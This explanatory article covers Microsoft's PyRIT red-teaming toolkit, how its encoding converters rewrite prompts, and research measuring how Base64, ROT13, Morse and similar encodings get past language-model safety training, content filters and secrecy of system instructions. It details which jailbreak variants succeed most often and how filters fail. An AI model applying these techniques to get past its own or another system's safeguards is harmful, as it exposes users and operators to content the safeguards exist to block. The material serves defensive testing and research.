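# PyRIT's encoding converters and the testing of language-model safeguards

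## What PyRIT is and how its encoding converters rewrite a prompt

PyRIT, short for Python Risk Identification Tool, is open-source software that helps testers look for security and safety flaws in generative AI. Microsoft's AI Red Team built it and has developed it in public with outside contributors since February 2024. Red teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary or a careless user would, to find failures before release. A tester can use PyRIT to script much of this work. The tester supplies the test requests and names a target, which is the model or application that receives them, and PyRIT sends the requests, then stores and scores the answers.

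Commercial language-model products commonly have two kinds of safeguard against harmful requests. Safety training teaches the model to refuse them. A separate content filter checks the prompt, the response or both, and can block a request that the model would have answered. Both safeguards can fail when a harmful request is not in ordinary English, so a developer who has tested them only on ordinary English knows little about how they will treat the same requests in another form.

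A PyRIT converter transforms a prompt before it goes to the target, or a response after it comes back. An encoding converter does this with a fixed, public rule that anyone can reverse. Familiar examples include Base64, ROT13, the Caesar cipher, Atbash, binary and Morse code. A tester can use any of them to check whether a safeguard recognises a request only in plain text.

If a model refuses a request in English but answers the same request encoded in Base64, the refusal depended on how the request was written, and the tester has found a real gap. If the model returns nonsense, the test shows almost nothing about its safety training, because the model may not have decoded the request. A content filter may let a Base64 prompt through because it does not decode Base64, but that matters only if the model behind it does.

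### From one-off scripts to a public toolkit

PyRIT began in 2022 as a set of one-off scripts, when Microsoft's AI Red Team had started testing generative systems. The team, a group of specialists in security, adversarial machine learning and responsible AI, added features as it needed them for new products and risks. Microsoft released PyRIT on 22 February 2024. It already had Counterfit, a tool for automating red teaming that it had published in 2021 for classical machine-learning systems. Microsoft says Counterfit did not meet the team's needs for generative AI because the underlying principles and the threat surface had changed.

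With generative AI, testers now look for security failures and, at the same time, for what Microsoft calls responsible AI failures, such as unfair or ungrounded content. Architectures also vary widely, from standalone applications to assistants inside existing products, and their inputs and outputs can be text, images or sound. The systems are also probabilistic, so the same input can give different outputs, and a small change of wording can shift the output too. This matters most for converters, because one refusal of a Morse-code prompt is weak evidence when a second attempt may go differently, and testers don't want to type many forms of many requests several times. Microsoft still insisted that automation does not replace manual probing, which testers often need to find blind spots.

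The project's own paper, *PyRIT* (2024), reports about 1,500 stars and 266 forks on the code-sharing site GitHub on 1 July 2024. In April 2025 Microsoft built the toolkit into its cloud platform Azure AI Foundry, as it announced in *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025). By the autumn of 2026 PyRIT had about 4,500 stars and 900 forks on GitHub, according to *PyRIT Assess*, a review of the tool by the consultancy Rubinlake.

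Rubinlake dates version 1.0.0 to 24 July 2026 and version 1.1.0 to 4 September 2026. In early December 2026, Microsoft's *PyRIT* page on the Python package index offered version 1.2.1. Version 1.0.0 renamed core concepts, including the class PromptConverter, now called Converter, and dropped the compatibility paths for earlier versions, so scripts from the 0.x series need migration. Option names and defaults in the 0.x documentation may therefore differ from the current ones, but the encodings are the same.

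### The six rules

Three of the six encodings replace each letter with another. With the alphabet numbered from 0 for a to 25 for z, a Caesar cipher with offset k moves the letter x to (x + k) mod 26, where "mod 26" means that the count returns to a after z. With k = 1, h (7) becomes i (8) and z (25) becomes a (0). Subtracting k decodes the text.

ROT13 is the Caesar cipher with k = 13. Applying it twice shifts each letter by 26 places, which restores the original, so the same routine encodes and decodes. Atbash reverses the alphabet by mapping x to 25 − x, so a swaps with z, b with y, and so on. It also undoes itself, because 25 − (25 − x) = x.

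Microsoft illustrates two of the converters with the phrase "Hello 123". Caesar with offset 1 gives "Ifmmp 234", and Atbash gives "Svool 876". The classical ciphers change only letters, but PyRIT extends them to digits. Its Caesar converter shifts digits, and its Atbash converter reverses their order, so 1 becomes 8. Standard ROT13 leaves digits unchanged and gives "Uryyb 123".

Base64 works on bytes. A byte is eight bits, and an unaccented English letter, a digit or a space takes one byte in the usual storage format. The rule takes three bytes, which make 24 bits, cuts them into four groups of six, and writes each group as one character. Six bits can express the numbers 0 to 63, and the characters for them are the capitals, the small letters, the ten digits, the plus sign and the slash, in that order. The first three letters of "Hello" have the numbers 72, 101 and 108:

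- as bytes: 01001000 01100101 01101100
- in groups of six: 010010 000110 010101 101100
- as numbers: 18, 6, 21, 44
- as characters: S, G, V, s

The whole phrase has nine bytes and becomes "SGVsbG8gMTIz". When the number of bytes is not a multiple of three, equals signs fill the last group, so "Hello" alone becomes "SGVsbG8=".

The binary converter writes each character's number in base 2. Capital H, which is number 72, becomes 0000000001001000 at the default width of 16 digits. Morse code gives each letter and digit its own pattern of dots and dashes, and PyRIT puts a space between characters and a slash between words.

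| Encoding | Output for "Hello 123" | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| None | `Hello 123` | 9 |
| Caesar, offset 1 | `Ifmmp 234` | 9 |
| ROT13 | `Uryyb 123` | 9 |
| Atbash | `Svool 876` | 9 |
| Base64 | `SGVsbG8gMTIz` | 12 |
| Morse | `.... . .-.. .-.. --- / .---- ..--- ...--` | 40 |
| Binary, 16 digits | `0000000001001000 0000000001100101` and seven more groups | 152 |

The letter ciphers leave a prompt's length unchanged, Base64 adds a third, and binary adds far more. The sample sentence in Microsoft's *Converters*, "tell me how to cut down a tree", has 30 characters. Base64 turns it into 40 and the binary converter into 509, counting the spaces between groups. Most of the binary output is padding, because each character becomes 16 digits and the first nine are always zero for plain English text. A tester can set the width to 8 digits, which shortens the output for "Hello 123" to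 80 characters, or raise it to 32. Many characters outside the Western European alphabets need more than 8 digits, and most emoji need more than 16. If a character does not fit the chosen width, the converter stops with an error.

The encodings also differ in how much of the original text's structure they preserve. ROT13 turns the tree sentence into "gryy zr ubj gb phg qbja n gerr", which keeps every word length and doubled letter. It always encodes a given word the same way, so a filter that blocks words from a list could add "gerr" beside "tree". One added entry wouldn't be enough for Base64, because the encoding of a word depends on where it falls in the three-byte groups. At the start of a text, "Hello" becomes "SGVsbG8", but with a space in front it becomes "IEhlbGxv". A filter would do better to decode the text before looking for the word.

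Morse code has no capitals, and PyRIT replaces any character that Morse cannot express with a row of eight dots, so a decoder cannot always restore the exact prompt. The Atbash table in Microsoft's *pyrit.prompt_converter.AtbashConverter* covers only the 26 Latin letters and the ten digits, so a prompt in Russian should come out unaltered. A tester who works in several languages has to check for this, or a test meant to use an encoded prompt will use plain text.

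Anyone who knows the rule can read text in any of the six encodings. Base64, ROT13, Atbash, binary and Morse have no secret key to protect the message, as encryption does, and the Caesar cipher has only 25 offsets that change the letters, few enough to try by hand. The developer of a content filter could decode all six with a few lines of code. So when an encoded prompt gets past a safeguard, the reason is that the safeguard did not cover that form of text, not that the cipher is strong.

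### Options that change what a test measures

Several settings that look like technical details change what a test measures. For example, Microsoft's *pyrit.prompt_converter.Base64Converter* lists eight encoding functions, four of which give nearly the same result. The URL-safe version, for instance, only replaces the plus sign and the slash with a hyphen and an underscore, which makes no difference for "Hello 123". The other four functions use different encodings, namely Base16, Base32 and two kinds of Base85. Base16 writes two characters for every byte, so the example becomes "48656C6C6F20313233". A model that reads Base64 easily may have trouble decoding Base85, so a test report that names only "the Base64 converter" omits which encoding was used, and the reader needs to know that.

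The tester must choose an offset for the Caesar cipher, either from 0 to 25 or a negative number to shift backward. An offset of 0 leaves the text unchanged. Microsoft notes that the converter shifts digits only when the offset is below 10. An offset of 3 turns the example "Hello 123" into "Khoor 456", while an offset of 13 gives "Uryyb 123", the same as ROT13. If a request contains a revealing number, such as a date or a quantity, changing the offset from 9 to 10 therefore both shifts the letters further and leaves the number visible.

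A tester can also convert only part of a prompt. PyRIT's ROT13 and binary converters work word by word, and they can select words by position, keyword or search pattern, or at random in a set proportion. For the other four encodings, the tester can select text with a wrapper called SelectiveTextConverter, or mark a passage with special double brackets so that PyRIT converts only the text inside them. With ROT13 applied to the last word, the sample sentence becomes "tell me how to cut down a gerr".

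Partial conversion disguises a prompt much less than full conversion does, and it tests something different. A keyword filter may miss "gerr", but a filter that evaluates the whole sentence still has most of it in English. The model might also infer the encoded word from "cut down" without decoding anything, so an answer to a partly converted prompt is poor evidence that the model can decode ROT13.

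The Atbash, Caesar and Morse converters can also add a plain-text explanation, which is off by default. It contains a description of the cipher, an encoded example, and an instruction for the target to communicate only in that cipher. This makes the model more likely to understand the prompt, which helps a tester who wants to examine safety training but keeps getting nonsense back. Runs with and without the explanation are different experiments, because the explanation also reveals to any filter that a coded message is coming, and the instruction to answer in cipher extends the test to response filters, which then have to check coded text too.

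The ROT13, Base64 and binary converters lack this option. In place of ROT13, a tester can use the Caesar converter with an offset of 13, which produces the same cipher and can attach the explanation. For Base64 and binary, PyRIT has a separate component, AskToDecodeConverter, which wraps an encoded text in a request to decode it. Microsoft credits the idea to garak, another open-source tool for testing language models. The request can name the encoding or leave the target to work it out, which is harder.

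### The wider library

The six are a small part of what PyRIT offers. The list for version 0.14.0, from May 2026, has 82 converters, 63 of which turn text into text. The remaining 19 deal with other media. They add an echo to a recording, rotate a picture, or put a prompt into a PDF or a QR code.

Some of the 63 are similar to the six, such as Braille, the NATO spelling alphabet and an encoding that writes data as emoji. Others make small changes to the spelling, for instance by swapping letters within a word. A few hide text from human readers, whereas the six at most make it hard to read at a glance. One of these few, AsciiSmugglerConverter, maps each letter to an invisible Unicode character, so the software receives a sentence that a person may see as blank space.

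Fourteen of the text converters use a language model to rewrite the prompt, for example by translating it or changing its tone. Their output can vary between runs, and each conversion requires a call to a model. The six encodings don't use a model and, with fixed settings, give the same output every time, so another tester can reproduce the exact prompt. PyRIT can also chain converters of both kinds, and their order affects the result.

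## How converters are used in an automated red-teaming campaign

A tester might use PyRIT to check whether a chatbot treats a request differently when it is encoded in Base64, starting with Microsoft's sample sentence, "tell me how to cut down a tree". A real campaign would use a request that the chatbot should refuse, but PyRIT would process it the same way.

The sentence starts as an entry in a dataset. PyRIT distinguishes a seed prompt, which is text to send, from an objective, which states what the tester wants the target to do. Here the two are the same, but the seed prompt could instead be a long story that leads up to the question about the tree. A scorer can then judge the response against the objective, which is clearer than a prompt that disguises its purpose, according to Microsoft's *Releases*.

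The attack component runs the test. The simplest, PromptSendingAttack, sends one message and collects one response. If the message is "tell me how to cut down a tree", the attack runs it through the Base64 converter, which returns `dGVsbCBtZSBob3cgdG8gY3V0IGRvd24gYSB0cmVl`, and sends that to the target. The target is often a language model, but it can also be something else, such as a storage account from which a second target later reads the text. A component called TextTarget only prints the converted prompt, which helps a tester who has to paste it into an application by hand.

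A response converter can change the model's response before a scorer judges it. The scorer may only check whether a filter blocked the prompt, or it may ask another language model whether the response contains instructions for felling a tree. If the tester sets no scorer, PyRIT reports the outcome as "undetermined", and someone has to read the response.

PyRIT keeps all of this in a database called memory. For each message, Microsoft's *memory data types* lists an original value, a converted value, the converters applied, the target, any error and the scores. In the example, the original value is the English sentence and the converted value is the Base64 string. The tester needs the Base64 string to know what the target received and to resend it exactly. The English sentence links the different versions of one request, and a reviewer needs it to judge whether the response answers the request.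 Comparing the two values also shows when a converter has changed nothing, as should happen when Atbash is applied to a Russian prompt.

The error field can record that a filter blocked the exchange. If the target reports such blocks, the tester can distinguish them from refusals the model wrote. PyRIT also computes a hash, a short fingerprint, from each component's class and settings. Changing any setting changes the hash, so a tester can tell apart two runs that used the same converter with different options.

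### From orchestrators to attacks

Older scripts and the project's paper, *PyRIT*, use "orchestrator" for what is now called an attack. Microsoft rewrote large parts of the package for version 0.10.0 and replaced orchestrators with executors, a broader category that includes attacks. The basic flow stayed the same. Microsoft changed "an orchestrator takes the prompt" to "an attack takes the prompt" and kept the rest of the sentence.

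The rewrite changed how a tester sets up a test. According to Microsoft's *Attack Configuration*, every attack now accepts the same four inputs: the objective, labels for finding the run later, any earlier conversation, and, optionally, the exact next message to send. Converters and scorers are in separate settings objects, so a tester can swap Base64 for Morse by changing the converter object without changing the attack.

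PyRIT also has registries, central lists where a program can look up components by name. They were already in use in version 0.12. Microsoft describes two types. A class registry holds components that the user configures with parameters at the time of use, which suits a Caesar converter because it needs an offset. An instance registry holds components configured in advance, such as a target with its address and credentials. A tester can then start a scan from the command line with little more than the names of a target and an encoding.

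### Stacking, and why order matters

A tester can stack converters so that each works on the output of the one before. In Microsoft's example, the first converter asks a language model to rephrase a sentence about cutting down a tree, and the second puts dashes between the letters. The target receives a question about the steps to fell a tree, which begins "C-a-n" and ends "t-r-e-e-?". If the order were reversed, the language model would have to rephrase a sentence already full of dashes, and it might misread the sentence or drop the dashes.

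The example also rewords the request, changing "cut down" to "fell" and phrasing it as a polite question. If a target refused the original and answered this version, the tester would need to send the reworded sentence without dashes to find out whether the dashes or the new wording made the difference.

Order matters for encodings too. "Hello 123" becomes "VXJ5eWIgMTIz" if ROT13 is applied before Base64, and "FTIfoT8tZGVm" if Base64 is applied first. A target that recognises Base64 can decode the first string into ROT13 text, which keeps the original word lengths and spacing. The second string looks like Base64 but decodes to nonsense unless the target reverses the ROT13 first.

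### Converting the response

Response converters transform the model's answers, just as request converters transform prompts. In Microsoft's example, a request converter translates "What is the capital of France?" into French, and a response converter translates the model's French answer into English. PyRIT's memory also stores both versions of the answer, so a tester can check the translation.

The same arrangement can decode a response in cipher. Applying ROT13 or Atbash twice restores the original text, so a tester can use the same converter for the prompt and the response. But PyRIT applies response converters to every response, and a target that receives ROT13 may well answer in English. The converter would then turn a refusal that begins "I'm sorry" into "V'z fbeel", and a scorer that reads only the converted response might not recognise it as a refusal.

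### Asking the target to decode

An encoded prompt normally leaves the target to decode the text and then act on it. AskToDecodeConverter instead wraps the encoded text in a question such as "What does this mean?" According to Microsoft's *pyrit.prompt_converter.AskToDecodeConverter*, this tests whether a system will decode potentially harmful content when explicitly asked. If the encoded text is "tell me how to cut down a tree", the target complies by writing out that sentence, even if it gives no advice about trees. The wrapper has to come last in the stack, or the next converter would encode the question too.

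PyRIT's ready-made Encoding scenario is modelled on an encoding probe in NVIDIA's garak, whose stated goal is to "make the model say an encoded payload". Four of PyRIT's seven request templates come from garak, and Microsoft added the other three. This kind of test makes sense when the text itself is harmful. By default, the scenario uses slurs and snippets of malicious web code, and an application that repeats either has a problem whether or not the model follows any instruction.

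The scenario offers 17 encodings, including Base64, ROT13, Atbash and Morse, but not Caesar or PyRIT's binary converter. It applies them one at a time. Microsoft's *Source code for pyrit.scenario.scenarios.garak.encoding* shows 21 converter settings for the 17 encodings. PyRIT encodes the seed with each setting and sends the result once on its own and once with each of garak's four templates, so a full run makes 105 encoded requests from a single seed.

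### From one prompt to a campaign

Testers usually summarize a campaign by its attack success rate, the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. If 6 of 50 Base64 prompts succeed, the rate is 12%. Testers should state what counts as an attempt when they report the rate. If they send one seed prompt ten times and it succeeds once, the rate is 10% if each send counts as an attempt, but 100% if all ten count as one.

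Automation is useful because the number of requests grows quickly. The table starts from 50 seeds and the six encodings.

| Versions of each seed | Requests | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 50 | 50 |
| Six encodings, one at a time | 300 | 350 |
| Every ordered pair of different encodings (6 × 5 = 30) | 1,500 | 1,850 |

Some pairs of converters waste requests. Morse output has no letters or digits, so Caesar, ROT13 and Atbash leave it unchanged, and ROT13 also leaves binary unchanged. ROT13 can come before or after either Atbash or Caesar with the same result. With a Caesar offset of 1, six of the 30 pairs duplicate another version, so the 1,850 requests contain only 1,550 different prompts. Base64 followed by Morse is worse than a duplicate because Morse drops the difference between capital and lowercase letters, which Base64 depends on, so the target would have to guess at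 the original.

Exact repeats are still useful because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which describes the work of Microsoft's red team, gives this variation as one reason for testing at scale, which helps the team estimate how likely a failure is. Ten repeats of everything in the table would take 18,500 requests, and a scorer that uses a language model would add at least one more call per response.

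The 50 plain-text requests are a small part of the total, but the other results are hard to interpret without them. Suppose again that 6 of 50 Base64 prompts succeed. If the target also answers those six requests in plain English, the encoding made no difference, and the tester has found a gap in the safeguards that any user could exploit. If it refuses all six in English, the encoding is the likely reason they succeeded, and repeating the tests can show whether chance played a part. The tester has to compare results seed by seed, because two versions can have the same success rate but fail on different requests.

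PyRIT's Encoding scenario adds a plain-text baseline by default, and a sample run in Microsoft's *Garak Scenarios* shows why this is useful. From one seed, PyRIT made 20 Base64 attempts against GPT-4o, and 90% of them succeeded. The single plain-text attempt also succeeded, so the run gives no sign that Base64 got past a safeguard. The 20 attempts were also much alike, since they came from four nearly identical Base64 functions, each used with five wrappings. Microsoft notes that it had not yet run an official evaluation of the scorer in this configuration. The run is meant to demonstrate the software, and documentation like this cannot establish how often PyRIT finds failures.

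### When a second model writes the prompts

The methods described so far send fixed prompts in bulk, one message per attempt. In many multi-turn attacks, a second language model instead writes the next message based on the target's last response. A scorer evaluates the result, and the loop continues until the attack succeeds or reaches a turn limit. One of these attacks, Crescendo, begins with harmless questions and escalates gradually. Other multi-turn attacks need no second model because they follow a fixed script or split one request across several messages.

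Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks* describes multi-turn attacks as more reliable than single messages at drawing out harmful content, but they take more requests and scoring. With 50 objectives and a limit of ten turns per objective, a campaign could need 500 requests to the target, 500 to the second model and 500 rounds of scoring.

Converters are optional here. The second model can write in English while a converter encodes each message, and if the target answers in cipher, a response converter can decode the answer. But the second model adapts to the target's replies, so an encoded conversation and a plain one soon contain different requests. Bulk sending is better for measuring the encoding's effect because it allows a seed-by-seed comparison, whereas here a tester would need many conversations of both kinds.

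### How scoring goes wrong

An attack success rate is only as accurate as the scorer, and responses in encoded exchanges are easy to misjudge. The default scorer in the Encoding scenario, for example, returns true if the response matches the original request, the converted request or a stored decoded text, according to Microsoft's *pyrit.score.DecodingScorer*. That suits a test of whether a model will repeat a slur, but not a test of whether it will carry out an encoded request.

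The next table compares this rule with two others, one that counts any response except a refusal as a success and one that counts only responses containing steps for felling a tree. The target received the tree sentence in Base64.

| Response | Matches the request | Is not a refusal | Contains the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps for felling a tree | No | Yes | Yes |
| The decoded sentence and nothing more | Yes | Yes | No |
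| The Base64 string repeated | Yes | Yes | No |
| Garbled text, or an answer to a misread question | No | Yes | No |
| A refusal in English | No | No | No |

In a test of compliance, only the first response is a real success, and the matching rule misses it unless the response happens to repeat the request. The same rule counts a response that only decodes the text as a success, and even an echo, which a model can produce without understanding the text. The rule that checks for refusals also counts garbled output as a success, so a model that is bad at Base64 could get a worse safety score than one that reads it well and refuses.

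Matching can also be too strict. By default PyRIT ignores capitalization but otherwise requires an exact match, so one wrong letter in a long decoded sentence turns a success into a failure. garak has an additional detector that scores partial decodings between 0 and 1.

The third rule requires a judge that can distinguish instructions from discussion of the subject, which language models sometimes fail to do even in plain English. In Microsoft's demonstration of Crescendo, the objective was to get step-by-step instructions for picking a lock, but the scoring model gave the top score to a reply that was mostly a survey of tools and their history. PyRIT stores the scorer's rationale with each score, so a tester can compare a sample of the successful responses with the original requests before reporting a rate.

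## What controlled experiments show about encoded prompts

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) explains why language models may follow Base64 requests that they should refuse. Models can read Base64 because they encountered it in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn from an enormous body of text. Safety training comes later and covers much less. In 2023 it probably included no Base64 requests, so a model could follow such a request but had never learned to refuse one. The paper calls this problem mismatched generalization, meaning that a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training does not cover. The models were proprietary, so the researchers could support this explanation only indirectly, by testing how the models behaved.

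The researchers presented 32 harmful requests in 30 different ways to GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. Half of the requests came from OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 and half from Anthropic's red-teaming data, so they were the kind that the developers had trained their models to refuse. The researchers labelled every response by hand as an answer, a refusal or unclear. A response was unclear if the model had misunderstood the request or answered a different one. The table gives percentages of the 32 requests.

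| How the request was sent | GPT-4: answered / refused / unclear | Claude v1.3: answered / refused / unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 3 / 94 / 3 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Base64, asking for a reply in Base64 | 34 / 66 / 0 | 38 / 56 / 6 |
| Base64 string alone | 16 / 81 / 3 | 3 / 94 / 3 |
| ROT13 | 16 / 22 / 62 | 3 / 6 / 91 |

Base64 clearly got past some of the safety training, but even in 2023 GPT-4 and Claude refused most of the requests. Prompts that also asked for a reply in Base64 succeeded much more often than the encoded string alone. PyRIT's Base64 converter sends only the string unless the tester adds something. Combining Base64 with two techniques that also work in plain English raised the attack's success rate to 56% for GPT-4 and 66% for Claude.

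In the version of the test that asked for a Base64 reply, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only one of the 32 requests, and 91% of its responses were unclear. It looked safer than GPT-4 on this test because it could not read the prompts. Wei and colleagues expected encoded prompts to become a bigger problem as models improved. They suggested that GPT-5 might be able to follow instructions in ROT13, which GPT-4 could not do reliably.

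### Two conditions for a failure

An encoded prompt gets past safety training only if the model decodes the request and then complies with it:

P(failure) = P(decodes) × P(complies, given that it decoded)

P stands for probability, and the last factor counts only the prompts that the model managed to decode.

Suppose models A and B each receive 100 harmful requests in Morse code and each answer four. Model A decodes 80 of the requests and complies with 5% of those. Model B decodes only five and complies with 80% of those. Both have an attack success rate of 4%, but A has fairly good safety training, while B can barely read Morse. If B's developer improved its decoding so that it could read 80 requests and changed nothing else, B would answer 64 of them.

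GPT-4's ROT13 results look more like model B's. GPT-4 answered five of the 32 requests, the same number as for the Base64 string alone, but 20 of its responses were unclear. It therefore answered 42% of the 12 requests that it clearly answered or refused. This figure is rough because the sample is very small and a model can refuse a coded prompt without decoding it.

### How well models decode

A tester can estimate the first factor separately by sending harmless text in the same encoding and asking for the original. Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, did this with 501 texts, ranging from news headlines to Shakespeare. They converted each text in nine ways, three of which are also in PyRIT's six, and counted how often a model recovered it exactly. These are the percentages when the prompt contained no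 worked examples:

| Model | Caesar, offset 3 | Atbash | Morse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98 | 92 | 96 |
| GPT-4o | 66 | 12 | 81 |
| GPT-4o mini | 41 | 18 | 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Large | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o did far worse on Atbash than on Caesar, although Atbash is no harder to decode by hand. Maskey and colleagues think this is because Morse and Caesar with an offset of 3 are common in training text and Atbash is not. If they are right, a good result at offset 3 may not hold at other offsets, and a tester who changes the offset in PyRIT should measure decoding again.

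The length of the input seems to matter less. Models process text in tokens, which in ordinary English are often whole words. Encoding breaks up familiar words, so the same text takes more tokens even if it has no more characters. With GPT-4's tokenizer, the Caesar texts took 2.48 times as many tokens as the originals, the Atbash texts 2.44 times and the Morse texts 6.90 times. GPT-4o still read Morse better than Caesar or Atbash.

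Worked examples helped some models. When the prompt included one solved example for each of the nine methods, GPT-4o's score rose from 66% to 90% on Caesar but only from 12% to 17% on Atbash. With the same examples, o4-mini, a small reasoning model, recovered 88% of the Atbash texts.

The formula simplifies decoding by treating it as all or nothing. GPT-4o mini turned a Caesar-encoded sentence about patients with hypertension into one about "patience with your expectations" but got the rest right. Exact matching counts this as a failure. A model that decodes a harmful request this well may still act on it, or it may answer a different question from the one encoded.

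Most models in the table date from 2024, and the best of them were already good at these ciphers. Some smaller open models, whose weights anyone can download, are much weaker. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried ROT13 and Base64 on three of them: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B (the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters). None could decode ROT13, and the Llama model could not decode Base64 either, so the researchers left those combinations out of their results.

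### Why the measured rates disagree

Published success rates for Base64 on open models range from zero to almost two thirds. Sarabamoun (2025), in *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models*, reports 64.3% across seven models. Orgad and colleagues say Base64 had limited effect on the two Qwen models. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports still lower rates, between 0 and 1.5% on five open models before any defence was added.

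Sarabamoun's most striking figure is 94% for Phi-3 Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. That rate covers a whole family of encodings, including Base64, hexadecimal, ROT ciphers and spellings that replace letters with numbers and symbols.

Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of models. Sarabamoun and Orgad's team had no models in common, and within Sarabamoun's seven the rate for the encoding family ranges from 28% for GPT-OSS-20B to 94% for Phi-3 Mini. The prompts differ too. Sarabamoun made all the encoded versions from ten base prompts, while Orgad's team used 150, so one unusually easy prompt could shift Sarabamoun's average by several points.

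The definition of success probably matters most. Sarabamoun relied mainly on keyword rules and other automated checks, and reviewed ambiguous cases manually. Orgad and colleagues used StrongREJECT, a classifier that scores each response from 0 to 1 and gives low scores to useless responses even when they don't refuse. Responses to Base64 prompts averaged 0.14 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.11 for Qwen2.5-32B. The effect was limited but not zero, since about a fifth of the responses scored above 0.3.

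The scoring rule can greatly change the measured success rate. In the 2023 labels, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3% of the Base64 requests but refused only 6%, so a scorer that counted every non-refusal as a success would have given a success rate of 94%.

Something similar may have happened with Phi-3 Mini, which is less than half the size of the Llama model that could not decode Base64. Some of its apparent successes could be garbled responses to prompts it had not understood. Sarabamoun gives no separate decoding rates, so this is only a suspicion. It is weaker for the four DeepSeek models in the study, because they write out their reasoning and Sarabamoun describes cases in which they decoded the request correctly before partly complying.

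In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, ROT13 succeeded on none of the five models, and Base64 never succeeded on Llama-3-8B. These zeros may not reflect safety training at all, since Orgad's team found that a later Llama model of the same size could read neither encoding.

Qwen2.5-14B appears in both papers. Its success rate was 1.5% in one, while 21% of its responses scored above 0.3 in the other. That cut-off is lenient, and a stricter one would bring the figures closer together, but Orgad and colleagues do not report enough to show by how much.

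*Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) compares converters in attacks that try to make an AI agent leak data. Unconverted prompts succeeded most often, at a rate just above 12%, and the rate fell as the conversions changed the prompt more. The paper describes Base64 as "reliably detected", even by models with 8 billion parameters. But the attack would also fail on a model that cannot decode Base64, so a tester would have to check that the model can decode it before concluding that the model detected the attack.

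### Fixed rules and model-written disguises

*Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) compares prompts rewritten by fixed rules with prompts rewritten by a language model. Two of the three rule-based methods split the request into pieces and lay these out as an equation or a probability formula, and the third scatters mathematical symbols through the text. Unlike Base64 or ROT13, all three leave the words readable. For the model-written versions, a helper model turns the request into a problem in set theory, formal logic or quantum mechanics.

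The model-written prompts succeeded 46% of the time across eight models, and the rule-based ones succeeded 11% of the time. Zhang and colleagues ran the rule-based prompts on only four of the eight models, all older ones, so this comparison is slightly unfair. On those four, the averages are 56% for model-written prompts, 11% for rule-based ones and 8% for plain English. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rule-based prompts succeeded less often than plain English.

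The rule-based prompts were easy to decode, but the models were hardly more likely to comply with them, so odd formatting alone had little effect. Base64 hides the words completely, so its effect could be larger or smaller, and this experiment does not show which.

The newer models in the study received only the plain and model-written prompts. GPT-5 answered 2.5% of the plain requests and 13% to 32% of the model-written ones, depending on the type of problem. Gemini 3 Flash answered 16% of the plain requests and more than half of the model-written ones. This kind of rewriting is closer to PyRIT's language-model converters than to its six encodings. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) found that the safeguards of several frontier models were weaker in ciphers taught during the conversation.

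### Decoding a request before checking it

Wei and colleagues concluded in 2023 that safeguards need to be as capable as the model they protect. One way for a content filter to meet this standard is to recover the plain request from the encoded prompt and check that. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this defence on two models that accept both text and images.

The target model first transcribes any text in an image and restates the request in plain words without answering it. The filter then checks this restatement. If it passes, the target answers the original prompt. In a stronger version, the filter also checks the text from before the restatement, and blocks the prompt if it flags either one.

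The team attacked each model with 100 harmful requests, each disguised in eleven ways, including Base64 and six methods that used images. They counted a request as successful if any of its eleven versions drew a harmful response, because a real attacker can keep trying. This rule greatly raises the reported success rate. With the best filter working alone, 66% of the requests succeeded against one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while the average disguise worked about 17% of the time.

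The next table shows results for two of the five filters on that model. Without any filter, 89% of the harmful requests got past the model's safeguards, and the model refused 26% of the harmless ones.

| Filter and what it checked | Harmful requests broken | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, original prompt | 77% | 48% |
| WildGuard, restatement | 68% | 62% |
| WildGuard, restatement and earlier text | 43% | 83% |
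| Llama Guard 3, original prompt | 66% | 29% |
| Llama Guard 3, restatement | 78% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3, restatement and earlier text | 49% | 36% |

Checking both the original prompt and its restatement helped with every filter on both models, but WildGuard then refused most of the harmless requests. These came from a benchmark built to provoke needless refusals, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals. Llama Guard 3 refused far fewer harmless requests but let almost half of the harmful ones through. It did worse when it checked only the restatement, because it was good at blocking requests disguised as program code, and restating them in prose removed the signs it relied on. None of the 30 combinations of model, filter and checking method brought broken requests down to 40% while refusing fewer than 70% of the harmless ones.

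The defence also took 1.9 times as long as a filter alone and needed 2.2 times as many calls to the target model.

The experiment shows very little about Base64. The target models never restated a Base64 request correctly, although ordinary software recovered the original from all 120 strings the team checked. Zhang and colleagues did not test a version in which such software decodes the requests.

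### Hardening system instructions

Encodings can also carry information out of a model. Many applications give the model system instructions, hidden text that sets its role and sometimes contains confidential details. For *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) wrote 46 system instructions that models refused to reveal when asked directly. They then asked seven models in plain English to print the instructions in Base64, Morse code and other formats. This requires a model to encode text rather than decode it, and the researchers first checked that the models could.

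As a defence, they had a reasoning model rewrite the instructions once, before deployment. The new version forbids revealing any part of the secret and gives this rule priority over anything the user asks. This defence needs no retraining, and the deployed model does not have to reason at length about each request. The table shows how often four of the models leaked any of the secret, even as a fragment or a paraphrase, before and after the rewrite.

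| Model | Base64 | ROT13 | Morse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 9% → 0% | 30% → 4% | 7% → 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4% → 2% | 17% → 0% | 9% → 0% |
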